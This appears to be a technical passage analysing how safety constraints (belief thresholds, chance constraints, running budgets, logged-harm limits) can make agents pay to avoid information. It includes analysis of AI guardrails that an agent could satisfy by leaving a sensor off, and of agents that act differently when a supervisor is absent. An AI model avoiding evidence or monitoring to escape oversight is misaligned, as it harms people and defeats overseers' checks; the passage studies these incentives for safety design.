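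The manager can take a measurement before deciding. The reading is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the structure is intact or 2 if it is damaged. Suppose P is just below 0.1. A reading above 1.5 then pushes P over the threshold and forces a repair. This happens 35% of the time. In another 3% of cases, the reading is below 1.5 but the structure is damaged, so the structure fails at a cost of 3. The expected loss is about 0.35 + 0.09 = 0.44 with the measurement, compared with 0.30 without it. The measurement is therefore worth −0.14 of a repair, and the manager would pay up to 0.14 of a repair to prevent it.

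If P is just above 0.1, the expected loss with the measurement is still about 0.44, but without it the repair is compulsory and costs 1. The measurement is therefore worth +0.56. These two values are the lowest and highest over all starting beliefs, and they differ by 0.70, exactly the size of the jump.

Without the rule, the manager would value the same measurement at about 0.01 of a repair when P = 0.1, since few readings would raise P above 1/3. At society's costs, it would be worth about 0.34 of a repair on either side of the threshold. The rule thus makes the manager pay too much for the measurement on one side and refuse it on the other, although its value to society is the same on both.

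Pozzi and colleagues separate the effects with an identity:

value with the rule = value without the rule + extra loss from the rule now − expected extra loss from the rule after looking

Just below the threshold, the rule does not yet reduce the manager's expected payoff, so the value of the information is 0.01 + 0 − 0.15 = −0.14. Just above the threshold, it is 0.01 + 0.70 − 0.15 = 0.56. If the rule does not currently restrict an agent, it can only make information less valuable. If it restricts the agent now but would stop doing so whatever the result, it can only make information more valuable.

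The same paper shows that these distortions have no general upper limit. In one of its examples, a rule imposes a large extra loss at some beliefs and none at the beliefs between them. A measurement may then be certain, whatever its result, to move the agent from a belief without the extra loss to one with it, or the reverse. The value of information is minus the whole extra loss in the first case and plus the whole extra loss in the second, and whoever writes the rule can make that loss as large as they like. Without a constraint, no measurement can be worth more than perfect information, but a constraint can make one worth more, as the robot's preference for a sensor that misses four people in five showed.

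A rule can also make the expected loss jump when it forces the agent to take a middle course. Pozzi and colleagues return to their example of two states and three actions, where the losses in the first and second states are 0 and 6 for the first action, 1 and 4 for the second, and 4 and 2 for the third. Without regulation, the agent would choose the second action when the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 0.6. They suppose that a regulation requires this action whenever that probability is between 0.15 and 0.85. As the probability rises past 0.15, the expected loss jumps from 0.90 to 1.45, so an agent just below that threshold would rather not measure. At 0.85 the expected loss drops from 3.55 to 2.30, so an agent just below that threshold values even a tiny increase in the probability it assigns to the second state.

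### Measurements that say almost nothing

Without a constraint, a measurement that barely changes the agent's belief is worth almost nothing. Pozzi and colleagues prove this by showing that, when the agent's loss is a smooth curve, the measurement's value is proportional to the variance of the later belief. A separate argument covers points where the loss has a kink. The result no longer holds when the loss has a jump, because a small change in belief can then change the loss a lot.

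The sensor that is right 51% of the time gives the robot almost no information about whether someone is there, but its value depends heavily on the robot's starting belief. At 0.08, the sensor was worth nothing. At 0.099, an alarm raises the belief to 0.103 and blocks the short route. This happens on 49% of trips, so the sensor is worth −2.95. At 0.101, the short route is forbidden at the start, but silence lowers the belief to 0.097 and opens it, so the sensor is worth +3.05.

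Both values are close to 3, half the size of the jump, because a belief that starts right beside the threshold will cross it about half the time if the signal is equally likely to move it slightly up or down. In the repair example, a very noisy normally distributed measurement can be worth anywhere from −35% to 35% of a repair, where 35% is half of 0.7. The manager just below the threshold dislikes a nearly useless measurement more than the moderately accurate one, which was worth −14%.

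A sensor can raise the expected loss by more than half the jump if one of its readings is much more likely than the other. Suppose the robot's belief that someone is there is exactly 0.1, where the rule still allows the short route. The sensor sounds whenever someone is there, and also on 89 of every 90 clear routes. Silence, which has probability 0.01, proves that the route is clear. When the sensor sounds, the belief rises to 0.101, and the robot has to take the detour. The sensor therefore raises the expected loss by 5.94, nearly the whole jump of 6. Pozzi and colleagues prove more generally, in an appendix, that if the loss jumps by δ, an almost irrelevant measurement can have any value between −δ and δ.

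For a regulator, demand for monitoring is therefore poor evidence that the monitoring is useful. An owner whose belief is just above the threshold might spend almost the price of a repair on an inspection that reveals nothing important about the structure, which would be a loss to society, while one just below it might spend as much to prevent an inspection. The effect requires a belief very near the threshold, but an agent that can choose its evidence can sometimes bring its belief there, as the robot did by choosing a sensor that left its belief at 0.098 when it gave no signal.

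### When perfect information is unwelcome

Unlike the delivery robot, Pozzi and colleagues' manager never avoids perfect information, because it would act on a danger it knew to be real even without the rule. Repairing a damaged structure costs 1 and leaving it costs 3, so a manager who knows of the damage chooses to repair it. If the structure is intact, the rule requires nothing. With perfect information, the rule therefore adds nothing to the manager's costs. By the identity above, the value of perfect information with the rule is at least its value without the rule, which is never negative.

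The robot, by contrast, would take the short route even if it knew someone was there, since its reward is 10 either way. The rule stops it, so it loses 6 each time the perfect sensor sounds. The table compares the two agents when each starts just below 0.1, with a signal that is wrong equally often in both states. The table's unit is the loss from taking the safe action, which is one repair for the manager and 6 units of reward for the robot when it takes the detour.

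| How often the signal is wrong | Worth to the manager | Worth to the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Just under 50% | −0.35 | −0.50 |
| 31% | −0.14 | −0.35 |
| 16% | +0.03 | −0.23 |
| Never | +0.20 | −0.10 |

The manager wants the measurement once its error rate falls below about 18%. The robot refuses every signal in the table.

Suppose the rule stays in force, but the robot also subtracts λ from its reward for each unit of harm. If its belief again starts at 0.08, it accepts the perfect sensor when λ is above 6 and the noisy one when λ is above 23.25. Above each of these values, the robot would take the detour after an alarm from that sensor even without the rule. At λ = 18, the robot's problem is the same as the manager's, with a preferred threshold of 1/3. Some jump remains until λ reaches 60, so an agent can care enough about harm to want good information and still avoid poor information.

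Pozzi and colleagues assume that their constraints are inactive when the agent knows the state for certain, because an infinite loss can replace a ban on an action in a known state. This works for many prohibitions, but it would not reproduce the robot's rule. If hitting a person had an infinite loss, the short route would have an infinite expected loss whenever the robot assigned any probability above zero to a person being there. The robot would then take the detour from the start, earn 4, and give up as much as 5.52 for a perfect sensor. The actual rule allows an 8% chance of hitting someone but forbids driving into a person the robot knows is there. Because of this combination, an agent indifferent to harm would rather not have even perfect information.

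The law makes a related distinction. Pozzi and colleagues point out that a person who fails to take reasonable care against a risk is negligent, while one who knowingly exposes others to it is reckless and usually faces a heavier penalty. Because knowing about the risk usually raises the penalty for the same act, someone who intends to go ahead anyway may prefer not to know.

### Which rules make some signal unwelcome

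The owner of a real structure makes many decisions over its lifetime, and an inspection today also affects what the owner will know next year. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to such cases with a POMDP. Each new reading can trigger a repair before the owner wants one, so even over a long life the benefits of monitoring may not outweigh the forced repairs.

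A single test shows whether a rule can make a free signal unwelcome, however many times the agent acts. Let l(b) be the agent's total expected loss from belief b onwards when it follows the rule. If l is concave, no free signal can hurt, by the same inequality that protects an agent facing a price on harm. Suppose l is not concave. Then there are two beliefs b₁ and b₂, and a weight w between 0 and 1, such that at the intermediate belief b = w b₁ + (1 − w) b₂

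l(b) < w l(b₁) + (1 − w) l(b₂)

We can then construct a signal with two outcomes. In each state s with b(s) > 0, the first outcome has probability w b₁(s) / b(s) and the second has probability (1 − w) b₂(s) / b(s). These add up to 1, so the signal is valid. By Bayes' rule, an agent that starts at b moves to b₁ after the first outcome, which has total probability w, and to b₂ after the second. The left side of the inequality is therefore the agent's loss if it doesn't look at the signal, and the right side is its expected loss if it does, so the agent is better off not looking. Whenever concavity fails, then, there is at least one belief at which the agent would want to avoid some signal.

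In the robot example, the robot's later belief that someone is there could be 0.02 with probability 2/3 or 0.2 with probability 1/3, which averages 0.08. The construction then gives a sensor that sounds with probability 0.83 if someone is there and 0.29 if not. The robot would earn 8 with this sensor instead of 10 without it.

The proof also applies to rules without a jump. If a rule reduced the robot's reward steadily from 10 at a belief of 0.05 to 4 at 0.15, the bend at 0.05 would still make the robot prefer to avoid some information. But the proof does not imply that an agent will want to avoid the particular sensor it has. The manager whose belief is just below 0.1 accepts a measurement that is wrong 16% of the time, even though the loss function jumps at 0.1.

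Kirk (2026), in *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information*, applies similar reasoning to games in which pessimism can cause a permanent collapse, such as a bankruptcy or a sovereign default. The chance of survival is high while beliefs are favourable, but it drops sharply at the point where the players change their behaviour. Kirk concludes that more precise public information makes collapse more likely, so the players should choose a less informative signal in advance. This is right for beliefs on the safe side of the drop. But Kirk treats the chance of survival as concave all around the drop, and a function cannot be concave across a jump. Just past the drop, a signal that might restore confidence would improve the chance of survival, as the sensor improves the robot's reward when its belief starts at 0.12. Ignorance can protect everyone in Kirk's games because an unfavourable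 belief triggers the disaster. In the robot's case, an unfavourable belief triggers the detour, so ignorance puts people in danger.

### Thresholds as guardrails for AI

Researchers have proposed belief thresholds as a safety measure for AI systems. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies guardrails that reject an action if its estimated probability of harm exceeds a level C. The simplest guardrail averages the probability of harm over all the theories the system considers possible, weighting each by how credible it is given the evidence so far. The delivery robot's rule is this guardrail with C set to 0.1. A more cautious version rejects an action if the probability of harm exceeds C under any sufficiently credible theory.

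The team tested these guardrails on an agent that repeatedly chooses among ten options with unknown average rewards. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion, which counts as harm and ends the episode. Each choice also provides evidence about the other options. Over 10,000 episodes, the averaging guardrail prevented all explosions when C was small but allowed many when it was larger, partly because the threshold applies separately to each action. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have a 93% chance of an explosion by the end, without ever exceeding a threshold of 0.1.

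The experiment could not have revealed information avoidance because its agent favours options with a high expected reward on the next step and does not plan further ahead. It therefore cannot pass up an informative choice to keep a rewarding one available. A planning agent under the same guardrail could, because the results of its actions determine which actions the guardrail will later reject.

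*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) keeps the threshold but separates the estimate from the agent's goals. A predictor estimates how much an answer or action would raise the probability of harm compared with withholding it, and the system withholds it if the increase is too large. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its predictions, so it should have no incentive to find an action safe. This addresses the risk of a biased estimator, but it doesn't settle who gathers the evidence. The predictor can also serve as a guardrail for a separate agent that does pursue goals, and the 2024 paper lists ensuring that such an agent hasn't learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate as an open problem. An agent that decides which sensors to switch on wouldn't need an error in the estimate. The predictor could correctly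 report a probability of 0.08, and the agent could keep it there by leaving the sensor off.

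## Constraints checked again after every observation

A chance constraint that applies once, in advance, is an expected-cost constraint on a harm that counts as 1 if it occurs at any point in an episode and 0 otherwise. The copying proof covers this case, so free information cannot lower the agent's expected reward. If the same tolerance applies again after the agent makes an observation, the proof fails and the value of information can become negative.

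### Offsetting a bad reading with a good one

Write H for harm and Δ for the tolerance. Under any plan, the probability of harm is an average over the observations the agent might make:

P(H) = Σₒ P(o) P(H | o)

A check in advance requires this sum to be at most Δ. A check on every branch requires P(H | o) to be at most Δ for each observation o that can occur. A plan that passes on every branch also passes in advance, since an average of numbers no greater than Δ is no greater than Δ. But a plan that passes in advance can fail on some branch, because a low probability of harm after one observation can offset a high one after another.

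Suppose the delivery robot has a tolerance of 0.075 and may choose its route at random. Without a sensor, it takes the short route on 0.075 / 0.08, or 94%, of trips and earns 9.62. With the noisy sensor and the constraint checked in advance, it takes the short route whenever the sensor is silent and after 92% of alarms. The probability of harm on those alarm trips is far above 0.075, but the lower probability on trips without an alarm keeps the overall probability within the tolerance.

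If the tolerance applies after the reading, the robot cannot use leftover tolerance from quiet trips on trips with an alarm. Its belief is 0.021 after a quiet reading, well inside the 0.075 limit. After an alarm its belief is 0.258, so it can take the short route only 0.075 / 0.258, or 29%, of the time.

| Sensor | Reward, checked in advance | Harm, checked in advance | Reward, checked after the reading | Harm, checked after the reading |
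|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.62 | 0.075 | 9.62 | 0.075 |
| Noisy | 9.88 | 0.075 | 8.94 | 0.035 |
| Perfect | 9.97 | 0.075 | 9.56 | 0.006 |

The noisy sensor is worth +0.26 to the robot in one case and −0.68 in the other, although the robot, the sensor and the number in the rule are the same. Without a sensor there is only one branch, so the timing of the check makes no difference to what the uninformed robot earns. It matters only once the robot has looked, and then the later check can only remove plans. So

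value with the later check = value with the check in advance − reward lost to the later check

Here the gain minus the loss is 0.26 − 0.94 = −0.68. For this robot and the noisy sensor, the loss outweighs the gain at every tolerance between about 0.065 and 0.258. Below 0.065, the robot is so restricted without a sensor that it still benefits from the readings. Above 0.258, the robot can take the short route even after an alarm.

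If a robot can randomise, its maximum reward falls gradually once its belief p exceeds the tolerance Δ, rather than dropping suddenly as it does under a belief threshold. The maximum is 10 up to Δ and 4 + 6Δ/p beyond it. Because this curve bends downward at Δ, some signals still reduce the reward, but weak ones reduce it much less than under a threshold. If the belief and the tolerance are both 0.1, a sensor that is right 51% of the time reduces the reward by 0.10, compared with 2.95 under the belief-threshold rule.

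### Blau's dilemma

Operations researchers ran into this problem in the 1970s, and argued over it for more than a decade in the journal *Management Science*. Their subject was chance-constrained programming, a method for choosing the cheapest plan whose requirements hold with at least a stated probability. Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which

0 > EVSI > EVPI

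EVSI is the expected value of sample information, which is imperfect data such as a survey or a test. EVPI is the expected value of perfect information. In ordinary decision analysis, neither can be negative, and EVPI is at least as large as EVSI. Both rules fail in Blau's example. By the copying proof, negative values can arise only if the tolerance applies again to the probabilities updated with the data.

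This invented example has the same pattern as Blau's. A clinic orders doses of a drug each morning at a price of 1 per dose and throws away what it doesn't use. It needs 100 doses on 92% of days and 200 on the other 8%. A rule limits the chance of a shortage to 0.1. Without a forecast, the clinic orders 100 doses every day and runs short on 8% of days, which the rule permits.

Suppose the clinic learns each morning how many doses it will need, and the rule applies to that morning's order. On a high-demand day, an order of 100 would make a shortage certain, so the clinic has to buy 200. Its average bill rises from 100 to 108, so perfect information is worth −8. Now suppose the clinic instead has a forecast that warns of half the high-demand days and never gives a false alarm. The clinic then has to place the large order on only 4% of days. On days without a warning, the chance of high demand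 is about 0.042, so the rule still allows an order of 100. The average bill is 104, and the forecast is worth −4.

The signs reverse if the rule applies to the clinic's ordering plan as a whole. A clinic that knows it will need 200 doses today can order none, because it would have run short with 100 doses anyway and the rule counts each day with a shortage once, however large the shortage. The clinic still runs short on 8% of days, and its average bill falls to 92 with perfect information and 96 with the forecast.

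A third way to control shortages is to charge the clinic for them. At a charge of 1,000 for each day with a shortage, the clinic would order 200 doses when the chance of high demand is above 0.1 and 100 when it is below, as it does under the daily rule. But because shortages now cost the clinic money, it values information very differently.

| Information | Value, rule applied each day | Value, rule applied to the whole plan | Value, charge of 1,000 per shortage |
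|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | −4 | +4 | +36 |
| Perfect | −8 | +8 | +72 |

Under the daily rule, perfect information adds 8 to the bill and prevents shortages on 8% of days. Better information looks worse because the rule counts the higher bill but gives no value to the prevented shortages. With the charge, preventing those shortages is worth 80, so perfect information has a net value of 80 − 8 = 72.

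Charnes and Cooper, who had developed chance-constrained programming in the late 1950s, replied to Blau the following year in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They distinguished the order of the two values from the fact that both were negative. They also objected that Blau drew broad contrasts between Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them.

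The dispute soon extended to the method itself. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, compared it with stochastic programming with recourse, in which the planner can act again, at a cost, after the uncertainty resolves. Building on Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, they concluded that chance-constrained programming was "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". The clinic illustrates how two models can be mathematically equivalent without being economically equivalent. The daily rule and the charge lead to identical orders, but they would give a manager opposite answers about whether to buy a forecast.

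Charnes and Cooper answered in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* that their critics had incorrectly analysed a very simple artificial example. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) called the point tangential in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* and kept their conclusions.

*Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (Jagannathan, 1985) considers a planner who knows the general form of a probability distribution but not one of its parameters, and who can draw a sample before deciding. It derives the expected value of the sample for recourse models, then extends the approach to chance constraints. Jagannathan represented the chance-constrained problem with a utility function, and in that version information never had negative expected value.

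LaValle (1987), in *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”*, objected that the utility problem is not equivalent to the chance-constrained problem it is meant to represent. The utility problem's good behaviour therefore does not refute examples such as Blau's. Jagannathan, in *Response*, said that LaValle had relied on a wrongly stated result in requiring the utility function to be linear in one of its arguments, and gave a counterexample.

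If utility falls linearly with the chance of a shortage, then a shortage counts as a fixed loss, and free information cannot lower expected utility. A function that stays flat up to a chance of 0.1 and then drops sharply would reproduce the clinic's daily rule, including the aversion to forecasts. But that function depends on what the clinic believes as well as on what happens to it, so it is not an ordinary utility function and Good's theorem does not apply. A reformulation therefore cannot keep both the rule and the theorem. LaValle is right about the clinic, whether or not the technical result about linearity holds.

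Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) returned to the exchange and used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming. The difficulty is real if the value is supposed to measure how much good the information does. Blau's kind of calculation instead correctly measures what an agent bound by such a rule would pay to get the information or to be rid of it. The clinic would pay up to 4 a day not to have the forecast, even though its patients would benefit from it.

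### A budget that must hold at every history

Planning researchers have since recommended repeated checks on purpose. In a recursively constrained POMDP, the formulation of Ho and colleagues, a policy has to satisfy a limit at every history, meaning every sequence of actions and observations it might produce:

W(hₜ) + γᵗ V_C(bₜ) ≤ ĉ

W(hₜ) is the expected cost of the actions taken so far, V_C(bₜ) is the expected future cost from the current belief, γ is the discount factor and ĉ is the original limit. The same condition can be written as a running budget. The agent starts with ĉ, subtracts the expected cost of each action as it takes it, and must always expect its future cost to stay within what is left.

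They add the extra checks mainly because of the rover that enters a tunnel it believes to be rocky. They call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction" and consider it unsuitable where safety is critical. A second reason is consistency. Under a single check in advance, the best action after one reading depends on what the agent would have done after a different reading, so a planner cannot solve the branches separately. With the running budget, the best next action depends only on the belief and the remaining budget. They also considered forbidding violations in every possible outcome, but judged this too conservative for an agent that is always somewhat uncertain about its state.

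Their tests show how common the offsetting is. In one, a rover chooses among tunnels, with a cost of 1 for crossing rocks and a limit of 1 on expected cost. A standard planner that checks the limit only in advance sent the rover into the riskiest tunnel 51% of the time even after it observed rocks there, and exceeded the running budget in half of all trials. When the planner recomputed its plan after each step, it still exceeded the budget in 31% of trials. The paper's planner never did, though it earned a reward of 1.03 instead of 1.61. In a larger test, where a rover samples rocks, it earned 11.77 against the standard planner's 11.98, and the standard planner exceeded the budget in 41% of trials. Both planners are approximate and had limited computing time, so these gaps are only rough estimates of how much the additional checks reduce reward.

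The team reported reward, cost and violations, but not how often an agent chose to look. Yet the rover in their original example has an incentive not to look. Without a reading, its expected cost in the better tunnel is exactly the limit, so it may go in. Half the time, a reading is unfavourable and the constraint rules the tunnel out. If the rover could cover its camera, it would get the better tunnel every time instead of half the time.

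The same definition gives exact figures for the delivery robot. Let the budget be 0.1, ignore discounting, and count switching the sensor on or leaving it off as the first action and taking a route as the second. A parameter k sets how many points in the history the limit applies to. With k = 1 it applies only at the start, as in an ordinary constrained POMDP. With k = 2 it also applies after the reading, before the robot draws a route at random. After an alarm, the robot can take the short route with probability 0.1 / 0.258 = 0.3875, which brings its expected cost to exactly 0.1. Its expected reward on that branch is 4 + 6 × 0.3875 = 6.325, and in total

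0.752 × 10 + 0.248 × 6.325 = 9.09

Ho and colleagues mostly study the case in which k is infinite, so the limit also applies after the draw. Once the robot has drawn the short route after an alarm, 0.258 counts against the limit, and the other routes it could have drawn cannot offset that. Every route it might draw must therefore meet the limit by itself. This is why Ho and colleagues can prove that an agent under these limits never needs to randomise. The robot has to take the detour after each alarm, just as it did under the belief threshold.

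| Where the limit of 0.1 applies | No sensor | Noisy sensor | Perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start (k = 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Also after the reading (k = 2) | 10 | 9.09 | 9.57 |
| Also after the route is drawn (k infinite) | 10 | 8.51 | 9.52 |

Checking even a moment later can reverse the robot's preference. At a limit of 0.075 with k = 2, the noisy sensor was worth −0.68. With k infinite, the robot without a sensor can't take the short route, because a single trip would use 0.08, which is over the limit. It earns 4, and the sensor is worth +4.51.

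A running budget can also give the robot a reason to look if several trips draw on it, because a reading might save some of the budget. Suppose the robot makes two trips with a total budget of 0.1, k is infinite, and each trip has a fresh 8% chance that someone is on the short route. Without a sensor, it can take the short route only once and must take the detour on the other trip, earning 14 in total. With the noisy sensor, its best plan is to look before the first trip. If the sensor stays silent, the robot takes the short route, which uses 0.021 of the budget. The remaining 0.079 is just too little for another short trip without looking, so it uses the sensor again. If the first reading is an alarm, the robot takes the detour and still has the whole 0.1, which is enough to take the short route on the second trip with the sensor off. This plan earns 17.39 on average.

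If each trip had its own full tolerance of 0.1, the robot would never look. It would earn 20 and have a 15% chance of hitting someone at least once.

### Limits on what the agent will believe later

*Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2023) places the limit on future beliefs themselves. A sequence of future beliefs passes if every belief in it gives a probability of at least δ that the agent is in a safe state, and the proportion of sequences that fail must be at most ε. With ε = 0, every sequence must pass, so a planner can discard an action as soon as it finds one possible observation that would lead to a failing belief.

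They introduced the rule because they considered a chance constraint applied in advance too coarse. Such a constraint averages over safe and unsafe paths without regard to which later belief each path belongs to, so it is "oblivious to the distribution of future beliefs". They prove that if the agent commits to a fixed sequence of actions, the observations drop out of the constraint entirely. The copying proof relies on this property. They treat it as a defect, but it also keeps the advance constraint from rewarding ignorance.

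With δ = 0.9, the robot may have at most a 0.1 chance of being in an unsafe state. If ε = 0, an alarm rules out the short route, and the noisy sensor again lowers the expected reward from 10 to 8.51. If ε = 0.25, the permitted failures cover the whole alarm branch, which has a probability of 0.248. The robot can then take the short route after every reading and earn 10, so it has no reason to avoid the sensor. But the rule doesn't limit how dangerous a failing branch may be. With a perfect sensor, the alarm sounds on only 8% of trips, and the robot could knowingly drive into a person on every one of them.

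The rule tests the robot's belief after each action and observation, so the result also depends on what the robot can detect after acting. Suppose the robot has a bumper that registers any collision. Before a short trip without the other sensor, its chance of hitting someone is 0.08, which would be acceptable. But on 8% of trips the bumper would register a collision with a person, and the robot's belief that it was in a safe state would fall to zero. With ε = 0, the planner has to rule out the short route in advance because this could happen. A robot without a bumper passes the test and earns 10, while one with a bumper earns 4, although both would hit people equally often on the short route.

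Ho and colleagues' budget avoids this effect. It deducts an amount for each action based on what the agent believed when it acted, so the short trip uses up 0.08 whether or not a collision follows, and the bumper does not change that amount. An agent under this budget can be better off not learning about a danger ahead, but a report of past harm matters to it only if the report also gives information about the future.

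### When the tolerance is zero

If the rule is that harm must have probability zero, the timing of the check makes no difference. In the sum

P(H) = Σₒ P(o) P(H | o)

no term can be negative. The sum is zero only if every term is zero, which means P(H | o) = 0 after every observation that can occur. A plan that passes in advance therefore passes on every branch, and a safe branch never has anything to offset. The copied policy remains available after any reading, and free information cannot have negative value. The same reasoning applies to a limit of zero on expected cost, provided that costs are never negative.

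The result also holds for a belief threshold set at zero, which permits an action only if it is harmless in every state the agent considers possible. By Bayes' rule, a state with probability zero still has probability zero after any observation, so an observation can rule out states but never add them. Any action permitted before an observation is therefore still permitted after it, and some forbidden actions may become permitted.

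Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, use a rule of this kind to protect agents while they learn. Their shield blocks any action that could leave the agent no longer certain of avoiding the bad states and eventually reaching its goal. They rely on an earlier theorem that whether a plan is certain to succeed depends only on which states are possible, not on how probable each one is. The shield therefore needs no transition probabilities, only a model of which transitions can occur. The model must include every real transition to guarantee that the agent avoids the bad states, while extra transitions only make the shield more cautious.

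With zero tolerance, the delivery robot starts on the detour and earns 4. The noisy sensor does not increase its reward, because silence never proves that the route is clear. The sensor that never misses a person but gives a false alarm on 78% of clear routes raises the robot's expected reward from 4 to 5.21, whereas under the threshold of 0.1 it cut the reward from 10 to 5.21. With this sensor, the robot behaves the same way under both thresholds, which differ only in what they allow it to do without looking.

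The result still requires that the act of observing does no harm. Carr and colleagues give the example of switching on a light, which is useful and safe unless there is a gas leak. A shield would stop an agent from switching on the light for as long as a leak was possible, however useful the light would be.

Zero tolerance is restrictive because it rules out any action with even a remote possibility of harm. Carr and colleagues acknowledge that a shield can be too conservative and investigate switching it off gradually after training. A very small tolerance would rule out fewer actions, but the incentive to avoid information does not shrink with the tolerance.

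Suppose the robot's belief equals its tolerance Δ, and the limit applies after the reading but before the robot draws its route. Give it a sensor that stays silent half the time, and only when the route is clear. Silence means that nobody is there, while an alarm doubles the belief to 2Δ. After an alarm, the robot can take the short route only half the time, so it loses half of 6 on half of its trips. The loss is 1.5 for every Δ up to 0.5, and no other sensor could cause a larger one at that belief. If the limit also applies after the draw, a sensor whose alarms are nearly constant and barely raise the belief can make the robot lose almost the full 6. A robot whose belief and tolerance are both one in a million has as much reward to lose by looking as one whose belief and tolerance are both 0.1, even though the danger is tiny.

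## Costs charged only when harm is detected

The constraints so far have limited either the harm that happens or the harm the agent believes likely. A designer who cannot see harm directly may have to limit the harm recorded in a log instead. Suppose the delivery robot has a limit of 0.05 on recorded harm, and its log records every time the robot hits someone, but only while the sensor is on.

With the sensor off, recorded harm is zero whatever the robot does, so the robot takes the short route on every trip, earns 10 and hits someone 8% of the time. With the noisy sensor on, the log records all the harm, so limiting recorded harm has the same effect as limiting true harm, and the robot earns 9.30, as before.

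| | Limit on true harm | Limit on recorded harm |
|---|---|---|
| Reward with no sensor | 7.75 | 10 |
| Reward with the noisy sensor | 9.30 | 9.30 |
| Reward with the perfect sensor | 9.82 | 9.82 |
| Worth of the noisy sensor | +1.55 | −0.70 |
| Worth of the perfect sensor | +2.07 | −0.18 |

The readings are still free and as accurate as before, but the reward for going without them has risen from 7.75 to 10.

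The robot would choose to use its noisy sensor if enough accidents were discovered without it. Suppose passers-by report a share r of the accidents that happen while the sensor is off. Once r exceeds 62.5%, the limit starts to restrict the robot, and its best reward without the sensor becomes 4 + 3.75/r. This falls below 9.30 only when r is above 71%, so at lower values of r a robot that maximises reward leaves the sensor off.

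### Where the copying proof fails

As the copying proof requires, a robot that ignores the sensor and always takes the short route earns the same reward and causes the same harm whether the sensor is on or off. But the designer now limits a different quantity. Write c(s, a) for the true cost of action a in state s, and let m be 1 if the log is running and 0 if it is not. The charged cost is

m × c(s, a)

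Switching on the sensor changes m from 0 to 1. The charged cost of the copied policy rises from 0 to 0.08, which is over the limit.

The switch controls both the sensor and the log, so it helps to imagine a robot with a separate switch for each.

| | Log off | Log on |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor off | 10 | 7.75 |
| Noisy sensor on | 10 | 9.30 |

The sensor does not lower the reward in either column. It adds nothing when the log is off and 1.55 when the log is on. Turning on the log without the sensor lowers the reward by 2.25, so turning on both changes it by 1.55 − 2.25 = −0.70. This robot has no reason to avoid knowing where people are, and it would accept the readings if they came without a log. Under a belief threshold, however, a private reading was enough to rule out the short route.

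Stricter limits make the problem worse. With a limit of zero on recorded harm, a robot that uses the noisy sensor again has to take the detour every time. It earns 4 instead of 10, so the sensor is worth −6. Zero tolerance removed the incentive for ignorance when the limit applied to true harm or to beliefs, but here it produces the largest incentive. A higher fixed charge has a similar effect. At 75 for each recorded accident, the robot gets 7.31 with the noisy sensor on and still 10 with it off.

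### How a cost comes to depend on the record

Designers of learning agents write a program to compute the cost. The program can use only the data it receives, so it charges only for detected harm, though designers seldom intend this.

Those data may be the agent's own observations. Suppose the program counts an accident only if the alarm sounded beforehand, because it uses the alarm as evidence that someone was there. Accidents involving people the sensor misses are then not counted. A robot with the noisy sensor can take the short route after 78% of alarms, which earns it 9.67, and it hits someone on 6.6% of trips. A sensor that detected no more than 62.5% of people would not restrict the robot at all, since recorded harm could never exceed 0.05. If the designer required a sensor but let the robot choose which one, the robot would earn the most by choosing one that misses many people.

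A log may also have gaps that the robot can neither cause nor foresee. If the log loses one accident in five at random, a limit of 0.05 on recorded harm permits 0.0625 of true harm. This is looser than the designer intended, but it still limits true harm, so the copying proof applies and the noisy sensor is worth +0.91. A designer who knows the loss rate can correct for it by scaling the limit.

Gaps in detection are more troublesome when the agent can foresee them. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one with a supervisor who is sometimes absent. The agent can reach its goal by a long path or by stepping on a yellow tile, and it is punished for using the tile only if the supervisor is there. The designer wants it to take the long path every time. The paper compares the problem to the diesel cars that behaved differently when they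 detected an emissions test.

Suppose a supervisor logs a random half of the delivery robot's trips, and the limit on recorded harm is zero. A robot that cannot tell whether the supervisor is there has to take the detour on every trip. If it can tell, it takes the short route whenever the supervisor is away and hits someone on 4% of all trips. *AI Safety Gridworlds* mentions the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates constantly feel watched, and behave accordingly, because they cannot tell when nobody is watching.

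### Rewards that count even when nobody sees them

A reward or cost can go unseen without ceasing to count. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, build this into a model with two parts. The environment generates a reward after every action. The monitor, a separate process with its own states, actions and rewards, determines whether the agent sees that reward. At each step the agent receives either a number or the symbol ⊥, which means that the reward was unobservable. Its goal is to maximise the expected value of

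Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ (rᵉₜ + rᵐₜ)

where γ is the discount factor, rᵉ is the environment's reward, seen or unseen, and rᵐ is the monitor's reward, which may be a charge for using it.

Parisi and colleagues give the example of a household robot that spills water while the owner is out. The robot gets no negative feedback, but the spill is just as undesirable. They write that such an agent should not treat damaging sensors or avoiding monitoring as an effective way to escape negative feedback.

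An agent in this model may still have a good reason not to look. *Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the left end and a large one at the right. The agent sees what a coin is worth only if it first pushes a button, which incurs a charge. The best policy is to walk to the large coin without pushing the button, because the agent gets the reward even if it doesn't see it, and avoids the charge. However, the agent has to push the button during learning to find out that this policy is best.

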